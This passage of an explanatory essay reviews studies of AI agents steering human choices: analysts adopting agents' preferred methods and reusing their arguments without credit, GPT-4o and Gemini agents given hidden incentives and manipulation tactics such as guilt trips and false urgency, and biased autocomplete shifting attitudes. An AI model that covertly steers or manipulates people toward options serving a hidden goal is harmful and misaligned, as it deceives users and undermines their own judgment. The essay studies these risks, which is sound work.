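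The analysts may also have had little reason to resist. If two methods are equally defensible and the agent is ready to carry out one of them, arguing for the other takes effort and brings no obvious benefit. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the agent's arguments from the convenience of letting it proceed. Testing an agent that argued for one method but was equally ready to run either could help separate the two.

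Anthropic's researchers strengthened the agents' preferences so that they could measure the agents' influence. An ordinary agent might mention both options or have no consistent preference, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often analysts adopt an agent's preferences in everyday work.

More worrying for groups, when the analysts later explained their choices, 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned that the arguments came from the agent. In a later survey, 52% of respondents rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these people about as much as it had influenced those who acknowledged its leading role. People's confidence was also similar whether or not they had followed the agent closely, so neither confidence nor a sense of ownership was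 a good guide to how much the agent had swayed them.

A colleague who heard one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect that an AI had supplied it.

Another 11 analysts chose to work without an AI. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with an agent, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 with an agent. The analysts weren't randomly assigned to these groups, and Mediafax notes that the 11 had less experience on average. Still, avoiding the agent's influence by working without it could make analysts slower and more prone to serious errors, and a trial of steering between two good options isn't designed to measure those effects.

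### Agents with a hidden incentive to cause harm

Two other trials come closer to testing manipulation that hurts people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three agents, all running on GPT-4o, a model now well out of date. The first was a neutral agent that tried to help. The second had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option. The third had the same incentive and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

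Each participant considered three hypothetical situations, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For the fitness tracker, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the buyer's budget and needs, and a cheap one with expensive subscription fees. The manipulative agents were told they would earn 100 points for getting the person to choose one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others and none for the good one.

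Participants rated all four options, talked with the agent for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The researchers treated the highest-rated option as each participant's choice.

| | Neutral agent | Hidden incentive | Hidden incentive and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
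| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden incentive and 35.8% for the neutral agent. The abstract's figures are probably wrong, because the effect sizes in the results section fit the figures in the table.

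In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the hidden incentive increased the rate of harmful moves by 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for emotional problems, compared with the neutral agent. The two effects are equal (0.68) on the paper's standardised measure. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible to manipulation over purchases, but they base this on the overall rates of harmful moves (49.4% for purchases against 32.2% for emotional problems), which include people who talked to the neutral agent. Those people also made many more harmful moves over purchases than over emotional problems. The purchases therefore seem to have been harder to judge, and there is little sign that the manipulation worked better for them.

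As in the trivia game, the size of the effect depends on the comparison group. The neutral agent was trying to help, and nobody made the choices without an AI, so part of the gap is the loss of good advice. The researchers also counted a switch from one harmful option to another as harmful, although the person may have been no worse off.

The list of tactics didn't increase harmful moves in either domain, and it may have made people more suspicious. Among people who discussed purchases, 28.9% of those with the tactical agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the agent with only a hidden incentive and none for the neutral agent. For emotional problems, the figures were 9.7%, 8.1% and 2.5%, which did not differ significantly. Most people still described the manipulative agents as helpful.

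The tactical agent rarely invented information, doing so in 3.9% of its replies about purchases and 1.9% of those about emotional problems. It relied far more on making people feel good, so a fact-checker would have missed most of its attempts to steer them.

### More manipulation doesn't always mean more influence

In a much larger trial, Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement.

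A third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments. Another third talked to an AI that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The rest talked to an AI instructed to pursue its goal with specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. After at least five exchanges, the researchers measured whether participants' views had changed and whether they would act on those views. Some of the actions involved what participants believed was their own bonus money.

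The percentages below come from the paper's counts. The first three rows include only people who initially disagreed with the side that the cards or the AI promoted.

| | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides on an investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides on a supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave money for a policy cause | 12% | 15% | 15% |
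| Staked money on their investment strategy | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up money for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues separate how often an AI tries to manipulate people (its propensity) from how well it influences them (its efficacy). In the policy conversations, the AI told to manipulate used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the AI with only a hidden goal. However, the two did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

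Telling the AI to manipulate people significantly increased the share who changed sides on a supplement and the share who became more committed to an investment they already preferred. But the researchers counted manipulation techniques only in the policy conversations, so it is not known how much more often the AI used them in the supplement and investment conversations.

Particular techniques didn't show a consistent pattern either. People were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the AI disparaged another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them, and less likely where it appealed to fear or guilt. But the AI may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting and would have been hard to persuade anyway, so this doesn't show that frightening people backfires.

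The counts are approximate because a language model made them. It was right on 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones.

The trial measured persuasion in general, not just manipulation. Neither side of a policy question was correct, and someone might have changed sides because the AI gave a good argument. The cards were also written to persuade, so the comparison shows how much a conversation adds to one-sided text and may understate the AI's total influence. The cards were unusually effective in the supplement task, which could be one reason the AI looked weaker there.

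Both trials show that counting suspicious phrases isn't enough to test an AI before release, because an AI with a hidden goal can influence people while using few recognisable tricks. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their one-to-one design only partly addresses the manipulation of groups.

### Warnings that did not reduce the effect

If steering works because it is concealed, warning people should weaken it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances*, tested this in the second of two experiments, which together had 2,582 participants. Participants wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested how to complete their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the attitudes participants reported afterwards moved towards it.

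PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started and told others immediately after they finished. Neither group's attitudes shifted significantly less than those of people who received no warning. Most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them.

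The suggestions also influenced people more during writing than when people read them as static text. The researchers take this to mean that people are influenced partly by working biased views into their own prose. Something similar may have happened to the analysts who repeated their agents' arguments, though Anthropic's trial didn't test it.

The result doesn't show that all warnings are useless. Warning people that a tool is biased doesn't show them which of their sentences it has affected, or by how much. The writers also had no feedback, unlike the trivia players, who saw the right answer after every round. A warning might work better if it named the option the AI favoured and gave the case for the alternative.

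People can protect a group by admitting when they don't know something, but AI advice may make them less willing to do so. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could reply "I don't know". When an AI offered deliberately wrong suggestions, far fewer people used that reply. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the AI, while confidence almost doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones barely helped.

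This could do considerable damage in a committee. Suppose two of its five members know the right answer and the other three don't. If those three abstain, the right answer wins by two votes to none, but if an AI gives them all the same wrong answer and they vote for it, the right answer loses by three votes to two.

### From one analyst to a committee

None of these trials measured a group decision, but the majority-vote calculation used for shared advisers gives a rough idea of what Anthropic's result could mean for one. Suppose five analysts work separately, all their agents favour the same option, and each analyst follows the agent 86% of the time, independently of the others. The majority follows the shared lean whenever at least three of them do:

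10 × 0.86³ × 0.14² + 5 × 0.86⁴ × 0.14 + 0.86⁵ = 0.978,

or about 98% of the time. If the agents all favoured the other option, the majority would choose the first one only about 2% of the time. A 72-point effect on individuals has become a 96-point effect on the committee.

The agents had much less influence on final recommendations than on how people weighted data, and committees more often vote on final recommendations. If each of five members supports expansion 54% of the time when the agents favour it and 36% when they don't, a majority supports it 57% of the time when the agents favour it and 25% when they don't. The gap grows from 18 percentage points to 32, although the 18-point figure is uncertain.

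Members of a real committee don't decide independently, because people with similar training may find the same arguments convincing. If all five analysts always followed or resisted the lean together, the committee would follow it 86% of the time, as one analyst would. The rate would be about the same if one member did the analysis with an agent and the others accepted the results.

Ordinary agents may also have weaker preferences than the ones in the trial. If each analyst followed the lean 60% of the time, a majority would follow it 68% of the time.

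Discussion could weaken or strengthen the agent's influence. Each analyst in the trial heard only the agent's side, while a committee member who had resisted the agent could argue for the alternative. But there is no demonstrably right answer to help that member persuade the others, and the other four may all repeat the agent's argument without realising that it came from the same source.

The calculation depends most on the assumption that the agents all favour the same option. If three of the five agents favoured one option and two favoured the other, the majority would choose the first option about 72% of the time. If a separate coin flip decided which option each agent favoured, as in Anthropic's trial, the committee would be equally likely to choose either option, however closely its members followed their agents.
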